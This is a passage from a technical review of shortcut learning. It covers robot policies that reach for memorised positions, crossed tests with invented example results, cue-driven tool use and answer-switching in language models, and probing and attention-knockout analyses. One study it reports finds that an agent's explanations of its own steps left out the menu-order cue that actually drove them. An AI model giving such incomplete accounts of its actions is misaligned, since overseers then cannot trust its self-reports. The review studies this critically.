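### When a familiar instruction triggers a memorised reach

The robots discussed so far mostly followed the scene and neglected the instruction. A robot can also follow the instruction and neglect the scene, as π0 did when it reached for the place where a named object had stood in training. Moving only the object does not distinguish the two failures, because the arm returns to the old place in both. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined two changes to scenes from LIBERO-Object.

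| Change | Scene shortcut | Memorised reach | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requested object swaps places with another | Goes to the old place | Goes to the old place | Goes to the object's new place |
| The scene stays the same, but the instruction names another object | Goes to the original target's place | Goes to where the newly named object stood in training | Goes to the newly named object |

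They recorded where the gripper first closed and assigned that point to the nearest object. After the swap, five of the six VLAs they tested closed at the old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the moved object. π0.5 returned to the old position in 121 of 200 episodes and reached the moved object in 42. In 14 of those 42, the object was now where other tasks place their targets, so a learned tendency to reach there could also explain the result.

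The policies behaved differently when the request changed. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA went to the original target's place every time, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200 episodes. π0 never went there. It made the memorised reach in 197 of 200 episodes and never closed on the object itself. π0 needs the instruction but uses it to recall a position, which helps explain its low score when no instruction was given.

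Either shortcut could explain some of the failures that Zhou and colleagues observed. When they removed the salad dressing from the scene, the robot closed its gripper on the empty spot, and when they put alphabet soup there instead, it picked up the soup. They say the robot inferred the action from the overall scene, but the instruction still named the salad dressing, so the robot could equally have recalled the position from the words.

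These policies do make some use of vision. Zhang and colleagues also moved objects by different distances in LIBERO-Goal and left their original positions empty. π0.5 reached every object moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those moved 20–30 cm and 24% of those moved farther. π0 reached 42.5% of the objects moved less than 20 cm and none of the others. The policies may therefore use camera images to make small corrections to a movement whose general direction comes from memory. A test that shifts objects by only a few centimetres could easily miss this failure.

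The results for π0.5 do not fully agree. Zhang and colleagues found that, after a changed request, it went to the newly named object's training position in 157 of 200 episodes and to the original target's place in only 36. Jiang and colleagues found that it went for the original target in 86.5% of trials. The choice of requests may explain part of the difference. LIBERO-Object keeps its targets in two places, and Zhang and colleagues used requests for which the two shortcuts lead to different places. Jiang and colleagues requested every other object in the scene, which would include some whose training position was where the original target now stood. For those objects, both shortcuts lead to the original target.

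That is probably not the whole explanation. A memorised reach would sometimes have taken the robot to a third object, but in 99.5% of Jiang and colleagues' trials with π0.5, the robot went to either the original or the requested target. The two teams may have tested copies of π0.5 that had learned different shortcuts.

### A worked crossed test

Suppose a developer has trained a policy on the demonstrations with the two bags and wants to know whether it follows the camera angle. The test below would show this. All the results are invented.

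Pairing each of the two instructions with each of the two cameras gives four cells, with 50 trials in each. All four cells use the same 50 starting states, so differences between cells cannot come from easier starting positions. The two bags swap places in half of these states.

The tester records which bag is nearest when the gripper first closes, or "neither" if no bag is within a distance fixed in advance. Scoring only the first close prevents a trial from counting for both bags. In one group of LIBERO-CF trials, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of trials and the usual object in 37.1%, which add up to more than 100%, so it touched both in some trials. The tester records task success separately.

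| Instruction | Camera | Tissue bag | Snack bag | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue bag | Left (as in training) | 48 | 1 | 1 |
| Tissue bag | Right (crossed) | 10 | 34 | 6 |
| Snack bag | Left (crossed) | 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Snack bag | Right (as in training) | 1 | 48 | 1 |

In the crossed cells, the robot took the bag indicated by the camera in 70 of 100 trials (34 + 36), a shortcut rate of 70%. The denominator includes the "neither" trials because excluding them would make a clumsy policy look more decisive than it is.

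The shortcut rate alone can mislead, because a robot that always took the tissue bag would have a shortcut rate of 50% without using the camera angle. The tester should therefore also calculate how much the instruction and the camera angle each change the robot's choice. For the robot that always takes the tissue bag, both effects would be zero. In the policy tested here, changing the instruction from "snack bag" to "tissue bag" raises the share of trials in which the robot takes the tissue bag from 72% to 96% with the left camera and from 2% to 20% with the right, an average increase of 21 percentage points. Changing the camera from right to left raises the share by 70 points under the "snack bag" instruction and 76 points under the "tissue bag" instruction, an average of 73. This policy does respond to the instruction, but the camera has more than three times as much influence.

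With 100 crossed trials, a shortcut rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, at 95% confidence. If no shortcuts had appeared, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or as high as 14% with only 20 trials. These margins cover only this one trained network, and training with a different random seed could produce a different shortcut rate. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists four common faults of robot benchmarks, including a lack of statistical significance and tasks that a shortcut can solve. LIBERO and another popular benchmark, CALVIN, failed several of the paper's checks.

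**Controls.** Three sets of additional trials help to explain a bad result in the crossed cells.

- *No instruction, with each camera.* If the robot takes the tissue bag with the left camera and the snack bag with the right, the camera angle is enough to trigger each task.
- *Only the requested bag on the table, in the crossed cells.* If the robot now succeeds, it can do the task from that angle, and its earlier error was in choosing the bag. If it still fails, it may lack the skill, as SmolVLA apparently did in the test by Gerigk and colleagues.
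- *A reworded instruction.* If "put the tissues on the plate" works much better or worse than the original sentence, the result depends on the wording as well as the task.

Swapping the bags also lets the tester check whether the robot is returning to a memorised place. Such a robot will take one bag in half of the starting states and the other bag in the rest, so its choices would look random if the tester scored only which bag it took. Recording where the gripper closed would show that it went to the same place every time.

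## Testing language models and tool-using agents

Spurious correlations can be harder to isolate in a language model than in a robot. A tester can move a robot's camera without changing its instruction, but rewording the instruction, the evidence or a cue in a language model's prompt can change the others. The errors can also be harder to see. An agent that relies on a stray tag may call the wrong tool and still give the right answer, while a robot that relies on the camera angle ends up holding the wrong bag.

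### Early doubts about instruction following

Researchers tested whether models used instructions at all before studying which cues override them. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another. They wrote more than 30 templates for presenting the two texts. Some asked the right question, such as whether we can infer the second text from the first. Others asked a misleading question, such as whether the text was sports news, or inserted an irrelevant remark about boiling fish flakes. A few contained only the two texts.

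The models learned from 4 to 256 solved examples, all in the same template. They learned just as fast with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. GPT-3, the largest model at 175 billion weights, showed the same pattern when given 16 examples in its prompt.

The examples may explain much of this result. Every example in a run called for the same task, so the models could work out the task without the instruction. That explanation doesn't cover T0++, which had been trained on many instructed tasks, though not on inference. Without any examples, T0++ scored 78% both with the question "Are we justified in saying" followed by the second text and with the question "Is that grammatically correct?" All the texts were grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have scored only 52.7%. T0++ seems to have worked out the task from the pair of texts and ignored the question.

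The templates still had some effect. Most models did worse with at least one kind of misleading question, and T0++ did better on average with proper instructions than with any other category. The answer words mattered more. After 32 examples, the median accuracy of ALBERT, a much smaller model, was 22.2 percentage points lower when it had to swap "yes" and "no" in its answers.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, examined instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks, each with a written instruction. They trained a model with 770 million weights on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. In one version of the training data, they cut each classification task's definition down to a list of the allowed answers and deleted the definitions of most other tasks. The model trained on this version did about as well as one trained on the full definitions.

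They also compared an instruction-tuned model with random guessing. With one training example per task, the tuned model answered 43% of the classification questions correctly, up from about 13% before tuning. Picking an allowed answer at random scored 42.6%. Tuning also raised the share of answers in an allowed format from 27% to 97%, so most of the improvement probably came from learning the answer format. With 200 examples per task, accuracy rose to 52%, which is too high to be explained by guessing.

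The results with shortened definitions are weaker evidence than they seem, because each prompt also contained two worked examples, and a model that could learn the task from either source would lose little without one of them. Kung and Peng also found that Alpaca, trained on 52,000 varied instructions, did depend on the definitions. When they shortened the definitions, its score fell by 3.4 points on classification tasks and by 9.6 points, from 44.4 to 34.8, on tasks that required free text.

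These models are now several generations old. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) reports that leading models excel at conventional instructions but often revert to patterns learned in training when an instruction is unconventional. For current models, it is therefore more useful to ask when something else overrides the instruction.

An instruction may work partly because of associations the model learned from its training data. "Think step by step" makes many models write out their reasoning. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout one stage of Olmo-3-7B's training data. Although "duck duck goose" describes no method, the model then solved 17% of a set of mathematics problems with "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt, compared with 6% after training on the unedited data. "Think step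 by step" achieved 15%.

In a related edit, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken", because "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in that stage. Making the model begin its answer with "Chicken" then raised accuracy from 2.4% to 37.2%, although the model still used the word for birds and food elsewhere. Beginning with "Okay" still worked just as well, probably because the model had learned that association in an earlier stage. All these experiments used a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions. They show that association alone can give a phrase its effect, but a model with further training may also use the phrase's meaning.

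### Grammatical patterns as cues

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied the grammatical pattern of an instruction as a cue that developers may introduce without noticing. They describe a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, so the pattern of "Where is Paris located?" is adverb, verb, proper noun, participle. If geography questions in the training data usually follow one pattern and cookery questions another, a model could identify the subject from the pattern.

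To test this, they trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 statements built from facts in Wikipedia. Each statement linked two names, such as Catalonia and Spain, and the model had to supply the second. There were 17 kinds of fact, such as a place's country, a person's occupation or a work's genre, and each kind had its own grammatical pattern. Shaib and colleagues call these kinds domains. At test time, they changed the wording in four ways and also presented facts from one domain in the pattern of another. The model with 7 billion weights gave these shares of correct answers:

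| Wording of the statement | Domain's own template | Another domain's template |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase with a different pattern | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Using another domain's grammatical template nearly halved accuracy, and a larger model's accuracy also fell, from 0.94 to 0.40. Replacing words with antonyms made almost no difference as long as the template stayed the same. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a spurious correlation between template and domain, and that grammar can override meaning.

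The antonym result is hard to interpret because some of the antonyms cancel each other out. In the usual statement about a country, the place has "a fundamental association with" it. In the antonym version, the place is said "to lack a superficial detachment" from it, which is close to a double negative. Other antonym versions do reverse the meaning, such as one in which the first name "rarely connects to" the second.

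The results with random words are a bigger problem. The random words keep the sequence of parts of speech, so a model that relied on that sequence alone should have scored well, but accuracy was only 22%. The paper opens with an example in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but the average result suggests that such answers are uncommon. By the paper's criteria, a model that relies on grammar should do well with both antonyms and random words, while one that relies on particular words should do badly with both. The OLMo-2 models fit neither description. They may have recognised the pattern only when the words formed a fluent sentence.

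The experiment also differs from a crossed test, which would use words that clearly specify one fact, such as "In which country is Catalonia?", in a sentence pattern that training had linked to another. Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept their statements vague so that the words would not reveal the domain. The model therefore had to learn to use the form of the sentence to determine which fact to supply. When they put Catalonia into the template for the domain "instance of", the model answered "province". They scored this as wrong because the expected answer was Spain, but the statement required only something associated with Catalonia.

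Remembering which names go together can't alone explain the fall from 0.92 to 0.51, because a model that answered "France" to anything about Paris would do so in every template. Such memory could still explain some of the answers that remained correct in the wrong template. It could also explain the correct answers to random words, since these were about as common in either template.

Shaib and colleagues then tested models whose training they had not controlled, using templates from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction data. One task was to label short messages as positive, negative or neutral. They did not know which patterns each model had seen with which messages, so they counted a template as in-domain for a message if the model labelled the message correctly with it, and as cross-domain otherwise. After they replaced words in the templates with synonyms, accuracy was 0.69 in-domain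 and 0.36 cross-domain for GPT-4o, 0.85 and 0.48 for OLMo-2 7B, and 0.33 in both cases for Llama 4 Maverick.

The method itself produces some of this gap. If a model fails with certain templates because they are long or confusing, substituting synonyms would not fix most of those failures, so the cross-domain score would be lower even if grammar played no part. The samples also seem to have been small, since Llama 4's in-domain scores for the four kinds of rewording (0.33, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.50) are all multiples of one sixth. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2.

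On a second natural language inference task, Llama 4 scored 0.84 in-domain and 0.81 cross-domain with synonyms. Shaib and colleagues attribute this stability to memorised answers. But Llama 4 also did better with synonyms and paraphrases than with antonyms and random words, which is roughly what they would expect of a model that understood the task.

### Tags that trigger the wrong tool

*Spurious Tool Use*, the study of tool-using agents, controlled the cue and the training more closely. Its agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion weights that could call a web search or a Python interpreter. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 mathematics questions, which usually benefit from Python. The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, whichever tools it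 used.

In each training run, the researchers added one of six tags to all the questions of one kind. The tags did not change what a question required. Three suggested searching: a line naming a web index as the source, the word "reference" in brackets, and a request to put the answer between answer tags. The other three suggested programming: the header of a Python notebook, the first line of a Python script, and the word "code" in brackets.

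To measure reliance on a tag, the researchers gave the agent the same questions with and without it and subtracted one rate of tool use from the other:

cue effect = rate of tool use with the cue − rate of tool use without the cue.

They calculated this measure for the tool that the questions did not need. The questions are identical in both conditions, so their difficulty cannot cause the difference. The next table shows the measure for the web-index tag on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that the agent was not trained on.

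| Agent | Searches with tag | Searches without tag | Cue effect | Accuracy with tag | Accuracy without tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.0% | +0.1 | 86.6% | 90.0% |
| Trained without any tags | 1.5% | 0.1% | +1.4 | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| Trained with the tag on factual questions | 40.1% | 0.9% | +39.2 | 83.0% | 84.4% |

The difference in the last row is 40.1 − 0.9 = 39.2 percentage points. The control in the second row shows that the tag itself makes an agent trained with these tools slightly more likely to search, so the association learned in training accounts for about 39.2 − 1.4 = 37.8 points.

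Accuracy alone would not have revealed the shortcut. The tag lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in the agent that had learned to search in response to it, and by 3.4 points in the untrained agent, which hardly searched. An evaluator who looked only at final answers might have concluded that training had made the agent more robust to the tag. The trained agent could search, disregard the results and still solve the problem, which is also why the reward during training did not discourage needless searches. Adding a penalty for needless tool calls almost eliminated them.

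The other two search-like tags also caused needless searches. The answer tags raised the search rate by 21.7 points on DeepMath, the source of the mathematics questions used in training, but by only 9.5 points on GSM8K. The web-index tag had a larger effect on GSM8K, raising the rate by 39.2 points there and 19.9 on DeepMath. The strength of a shortcut therefore depends on the test questions as well as the cue.

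Code-like tags on the mathematics questions had almost no corresponding effect. The first line of a Python script caused the largest increase in needless Python calls on factual questions, at 5.2 points. That line had already raised Python use by 3.4 points before training.

### Why only some tags worked

All six tags were equally predictive, because each accompanied every question of one kind and none of the other. Only the search-like tags worked, perhaps because the agent had learned more from the factual questions or because those tags suggested their tool more strongly. To test these explanations, the researchers swapped the tags, putting code-like tags on the factual questions and search-like tags on the mathematics questions. The table shows the range of cue effects across three tags and two sets of test questions.

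| Questions tagged in training | Needless tool measured | Search-like tags | Code-like tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Search, on mathematics questions | +7.7 to +39.2 | 0.0 to +3.5 |
| Mathematics | Python, on factual questions | −1.2 to +2.2 | −0.3 to +5.2 |

In *Spurious Tool Use*, a substantial shortcut formed only when search-like tags accompanied factual questions. The paper attributes this to two conditions. First, the agent had to learn to use the tool reliably. During training, its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. Second, the shortcut was much stronger when the tag matched the tool in meaning. According to the paper, these results suggest that agents may become more vulnerable to shortcuts as they become more capable.

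Two tasks are not enough to establish that inference. The agent improved on one and not the other, but the tasks also differ in subject, tool and test questions, and any of these differences could explain the result. The researchers also ran each condition only once, for 30 training steps, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

Competence may also be the wrong explanation for the pattern. On the paper's main test sets, the agent answered about 25% of the factual questions and 58% of the DeepMath questions correctly before training. After training without tags, it answered about 55% and 56% correctly. It started out better at mathematics but improved much more on the factual questions.

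This fits the account of learning from errors. If searching earns the reward and the tag is always there, training can strengthen the link from the tag to searching. If Python calls bring no advantage, training won't link a tag to them. By this reasoning, an agent that had already mastered Python before it saw a tag would also form little or no shortcut, because it would have little left to learn. The competence account predicts the opposite. Researchers could compare the two accounts by adding tags to mathematics questions that the agent already solves reliably with Python, and to questions that it is still learning to solve that way.

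The effect of a tag's meaning is better supported, because it appears within a single task. On the same factual questions, search-like tags had much larger effects than code-like ones. The agent had presumably learned from earlier training on text that a web index is related to searching, which made the tag easier to associate with the search tool.

The researchers also varied how reliably the answer tags indicated a factual question. On DeepMath, the cue effect was 21.7 points when all the tagged questions were factual, 12.1 when 90% were, and 11.7 when 80% were. It disappeared at 70%. The paper suggests a threshold between 70% and 80%. At 50%, where the tags carried no information, the effect was still 2.1 points, which gives some idea of the noise in a single run.

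In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in 2% of the training levels made the unintended goal much less common. Here, even with 20% exceptions, about half of the effect remained on DeepMath and most of it on GSM8K. One likely reason is that a CoinRun agent that ignored the coin could lose its reward when the coin had moved, whereas this agent lost no reward for searching needlessly if its final answer was right.

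### Irrelevant text can change the steps and leave the result intact

Irrelevant text can affect an agent's use of tools even if nobody has trained the agent to respond to it. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) asked a DeepSeek model to open a simulated door. A register in the prompt showed which key worked, and an optional inspection tool could only repeat this information. With no earlier conversation, the agent inspected the key first in 14 of 48 sessions. When the prompt began with a short exchange in which the user remarked that penguins are birds and the assistant replied "Understood", the agent went straight to opening the door in all 48 sessions.

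The agent opened the door in every session and used the same key whether or not the exchange came first, so the success rate would not have shown the change. The irrelevant exchange made the agent more efficient. The gain would be less welcome if the inspection could reveal something new, a case Yin did not test.

The order of the tools in the menu also affected the agent's first step. In a follow-up where either of two keys worked, the agent inspected first in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was at the top of the menu, and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was at the top. For four of these sessions, Yin later asked the agent twice to explain its first step. All eight replies gave a reason, such as caution, but none mentioned the menu order. Eight replies are very few, but they suggest that testers should vary a suspected cue themselves rather than rely on the agent's explanation.

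*CUE-R* (2026) similarly found that giving GPT-5.2 the same piece of evidence twice changed the recorded steps it took to reach its answers, but had no significant effect on how many answers were correct. The test used 100 questions that required combining several pieces of evidence.

### Claims and prompts that ought not to matter

In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested four newer models on multiple-choice questions in five languages. They added a sentence claiming that some source had chosen a particular wrong answer. They then counted how often each model switched to that answer on questions it had answered correctly without the claim. They turned off extended reasoning where they could, so the models mostly had to answer at once.

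| Model | "A subject expert" | "Most people" | Source correct 20% of the time | Source correct 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 27.3% | 25.9% |

Across all four models, the claim about an expert changed 41.1% of the correct answers, and the claim about the majority changed 12.5%. A neutral sentence of similar length left overall accuracy at about 50%, so extra text alone does not explain the changes.

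Whether following a source's claim counts as a shortcut depends on the claim. An expert's choice is evidence, and a model that is unsure of its answer may be right to defer to it. Gemma almost never followed a source that was usually wrong and often followed one that was usually right, which is consistent with weighing that evidence. Qwen3 followed both about equally often, so it seems to have responded more to the presence of a claim than to its content. A model that ignored every such claim would not be ideal, because some claims are useful evidence. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) finds that consistency training, one proposed remedy, has this weakness.

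Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for prompts that have nothing to do with the task but still change a model's answers. One language model wrote candidate prompts without any vocabulary from the task, and the search kept those that worked best on a target model. With the best prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% with prompts that an automatic method had written for each task. Other prompts made it choose the first option on a set of hard science questions 99.7% of the time, while a direct order to pick the first option did so 92.2% of the time.

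These prompts may be less irrelevant than their vocabulary suggests. To make a model choose the first option, the researchers had asked for prompts about being first. When they used prompts made mostly of meaningless characters, Qwen3.5-27B chose the first option only 56.7% of the time, so the meaning of the original prompts probably contributed. Direct orders were also far more effective for some goals. The same model complied 65.7% of the time when told to give only prime numbers as answers, compared with 15.4% for the best indirect prompt. However, gibberish raised accuracy as much as readable prompts did, which is better evidence that text with no relevant meaning can affect a model's performance.

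Most of the prompts worked poorly on other models and other tasks. OLMo-3-7B scored 14.2% on school mathematics with a prompt the search had found for medical questions, compared with 89.7% with the prompt found for mathematics. Batorski and colleagues also cite research suggesting that some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring, which marks correct answers wrong if their format is unexpected.

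The researchers in these two studies did not control the training data, so they could not trace the effects to a correlation in it, as was possible in the tag experiments. The studies show that a model is sensitive to certain text but not how it became so.

Some models are much less sensitive. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested causal reasoning under eight conditions, including irrelevant context and different ways of prompting. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost identically in all of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, varied considerably when it had to answer directly, but much less when it wrote out its reasoning first. Several other models showed the same improvement. The models that Ravikiran and Vohra tested might therefore have switched less often if they had been free to reason. However, reasoning is not always enough, since the agent in *Spurious Tool Use* could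 write out its reasoning before calling a tool and still searched the web for help with school mathematics.

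## Locating the cue inside the network

When a robot told to take the snack bag takes the tissue bag, a crossed test shows that it followed the camera angle instead of the instruction, but not how this happened inside the network. The network may never have encoded the word "snack", or it may have encoded the word without passing it on to the part that computes the movement. It may also have used the word to compute the movement but given more weight to the camera angle. The right fix depends on which of these happened, because teaching a network to tell words apart won't help if it already does so but acts on something else.

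Most of the policies in this section are transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. Only attention moves information from one token to another. In π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA, a pretrained vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a second network, the action expert, attends to the results and produces the robot's movements.

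### Heat maps

A heat map colours each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to a network's output. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues made such maps by dividing a classifier's score among the units of the layer below, then repeating this layer by layer until every pixel had a share. The shares add up to the original score.

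Researchers compared two classifiers trained on the same photographs, an older one based on Fisher vectors and a pretrained deep network. Both recognised horses well. For the older classifier, the maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the source of the photograph. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" score, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The deep network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly changed its score. In both cases the researchers used the maps to choose which edit to try, and the results of the edits are the real evidence.

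The deep network also relied on a shortcut, using the padding around aeroplane images to recognise them. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges, and on aeroplane images this padding was mostly plain blue. They looked through heat maps for all 20 categories but noticed the shortcut only after a program sorted the maps into groups.

People may do even worse when the cue is hard to see. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably relied on a planted cue, then tested three kinds of explanation, including methods that score each part of the input. None was effective when the user did not already know the cue, especially if the cue was subtle, such as a blurred background. The scoring methods also sometimes highlighted a cue the model did not use.

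A heat map may also fail to show whether a robot is using its instruction. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) mapped the attention of two VLAs during long LIBERO tasks. The image patch that received the most attention from OpenVLA lay on the robot or a relevant object more than 90% of the time. When π0.5 had to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, its attention moved from the stove to the pot. Good grounding would produce these maps, but so would a policy that had memorised what to do in each scene, because the scene and the instruction pointed to the same objects.

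The map is more informative when the two disagree. Jiang and colleagues changed an instruction from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce and mapped the attention from the words naming the object. The attention stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up. This is a single example, and the researchers do not say that the misplaced attention caused the error.

### Probes

Jiang and colleagues also used probes to test whether the policies still encoded the name of the newly requested object. For each of ten LIBERO-Object scenes, they used six instructions, each naming a different object, which made 60 cases. At each layer they examined in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, they averaged the activations of the instruction tokens and trained a linear probe to identify the named object. The probe was almost always right on held-out cases, both before and after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts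 a pretrained policy to particular tasks. Yet the fine-tuned robots mostly went for the scene's original target.

The probe's task was easy, though, because the instructions differed only in the name, and the probe was applied to the tokens through which the name enters the network. Probing the action tokens would have been a stronger test, since information about the name can reach them only through attention.

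A second probe on the same instruction tokens identified the scene almost as reliably. This is more surprising because each object appeared in six of the ten scenes, so a probe using only the words would identify the scene about one time in six. Information from the images must already have spread into the instruction tokens.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) report a similar gap between encoding and behaviour in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. In the late layers of all five VLAs they studied, a probe identified the type of prompt, such as a correct, empty or negated instruction, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials. However, an empty prompt is easy to distinguish from a sentence, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network represents what the sentence asks for.

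A probe can decode information that does not affect the network's output, because the probe has its own weights. Suppose a network's internal activity consists of two numbers, a for the instruction and b for the camera angle, each +1 for the tissue bag and −1 for the snack bag. The next layer computes 0.1a + 0.9b, and the sign of the result determines which bag the robot takes. A probe that uses only a will identify the instruction every time. But when the instruction indicates the snack bag and the camera angle indicates the tissue bag (a = −1, b = +1), the result is +0.8 and the robot takes the tissue bag. The probe would be just as accurate if the next layer's weight on a were 0.

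Gerigk and colleagues developed a training method that stopped most of their vision-language-action models from following a spurious cue, yet probes could still identify the task from the image tokens after training. A developer who relied on probes would have wrongly concluded that the method had failed.

### Blocking attention

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its internal activity and see how the output changes. Attention gives each token a score s and turns the scores into weights by dividing eˢ by the sum of eˢ over all the tokens. Setting one score to −∞ makes that token's weight zero, and the other weights grow so that the total is still 1. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced this technique, called attention knockout, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They applied it to models completing sentences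 such as "Beats Music is owned by". When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject, here "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the model's original answer fell by up to 60%.

A knockout detects only direct transfers, so blocking the route from the name will miss any of the name's information that has already moved to a third token in an earlier layer. Shi and colleagues' results for π0.5, each a success rate over 200 simulated episodes, show how much this can matter.

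| Attention blocked | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| From action to instruction | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 39.0% |
| Between images and instruction | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% | 0.0% |
| Both of the above | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% | 71.5% |
| From action to images | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The LIBERO-Goal results suggest that language plays a larger role in π0.5 than Shi and colleagues conclude. They consider its role limited because the policy relies mainly on a route from images to action, but that route appears to carry the instruction too. With the direct route from instruction to action blocked, π0.5 still succeeded 96.5% of the time. It could not have done so without the instruction, because the ten tasks share one scene, so the instruction must have reached the action through the image tokens. Blocking the earlier exchange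 between the instruction and the image tokens reduced success to about the rate expected from choosing one of the ten tasks at random. Measuring the direct route alone therefore understates how much the policy depends on the instruction.

The last column shows that a knockout can reduce success even when the blocked connection isn't essential. Blocking the exchange between images and instruction reduced π0.5's success on the long tasks to zero, but success rose to 71.5% when the researchers also stopped the action from attending to the instruction. The instruction tokens probably took on unfamiliar values once they were cut off from the images, and these values disrupted the movement until the second block kept them from reaching the action. OpenVLA's success fell to zero on all four parts when its actions could not attend to the text. The scene alone identifies the task in three of those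 parts, so the loss of the task's name is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Researchers can also add information to the network. Grant and colleagues ran policies without an instruction and edited the vision-language model's activity at the instruction's position. In four of five architectures, this restored the robot's ability to choose the right goal, whereas random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. Compared with a probe, this gives better evidence that the policies can use the information encoded there.

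In another experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activity during one task and copied it into layers 16 and 17 of the action expert while the robot faced a different scene. Excluding near-ties, the robot's movement was closer to the recorded task's than to the new one's 99.6% of the time. In 50 trials on a real arm, they moved the object 10–15 cm after the recording, and the arm went to the recorded position every time. By those layers, the activity specifies a place rather than an object, which fits the memorised reaches in the behavioural tests. But the action expert has only 18 layers, so the copy replaced nearly finished movements and reveals little about how the network had chosen them.

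### From the instruction to the movement

Jiang and colleagues estimated how much each part of the input contributes to the action. For each source token, they summed what attention passed from it to an action token across all layers, then divided the size of that sum by the combined sizes for all source tokens. Instruction tokens accounted for 25.6–27.9% for π0.5 on LIBERO, 9.7% on a real robot, and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. For GR00T N1.7, their share ranged from about 12% to 23.4%.

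They describe these contributions as weak, but it is hard to say how large the instruction's share should be. An instruction may only need to specify which of six objects to take, while the images have to guide the whole movement. The measure also counts any language information carried by image tokens as part of the images' contribution, and π0.5 apparently does carry language this way. On RoboTwin, the instruction's share was only 1.7%, yet replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced π0.5's success by about a third.

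Jiang and colleagues' "action lens" gives more direct evidence that the new instruction affects the robot's movement. The lens takes the policy's final step, which converts internal activity into an action, and applies it to earlier layers. They replayed the observations from one successful episode per model with different instructions and compared the resulting actions. Naming another visible object changed the actions decoded from earlier layers more than naming an absent one did, and a random sentence changed them most. The lens measures only the size of a change, so it doesn't show whether the action moved towards the requested object. The name still had some effect on the action, but usually not enough to change the robot's choice.

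Fine-tuning also changed how π0.5 represented instructions. Jiang and colleagues averaged the activity of the instruction tokens in each of the 60 cases and plotted the results in two dimensions. Before fine-tuning, cases whose instructions named the same object lay close together. Afterwards, cases were grouped by scene in the middle layers, but still by object in the first layer.

To measure this shift, they broke the activity down into 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation the scene and the named object explained. Let R² be the proportion explained. The scene's unique contribution is then

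U(scene) = R²(scene and object) − R²(object).

If the scene and object labels together explain 90% of the variation and the object label alone explains 30%, the scene's unique contribution is 60 percentage points. At every analysed layer from the second onwards, fine-tuning increased the scene's unique contribution and reduced the object's in all 12 components.

This shift towards scenes fits the robots' preference for the scene's usual target, but it may not be the cause. Even a robot that follows instructions perfectly needs to know where things are, so training it to move might make scenes more prominent in the network's activity. A useful control would be to fine-tune the same model on data in which every scene occurs with every request. If its activity shifted towards scenes just as much, the shift could not explain the shortcut.

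### Action margin and language share

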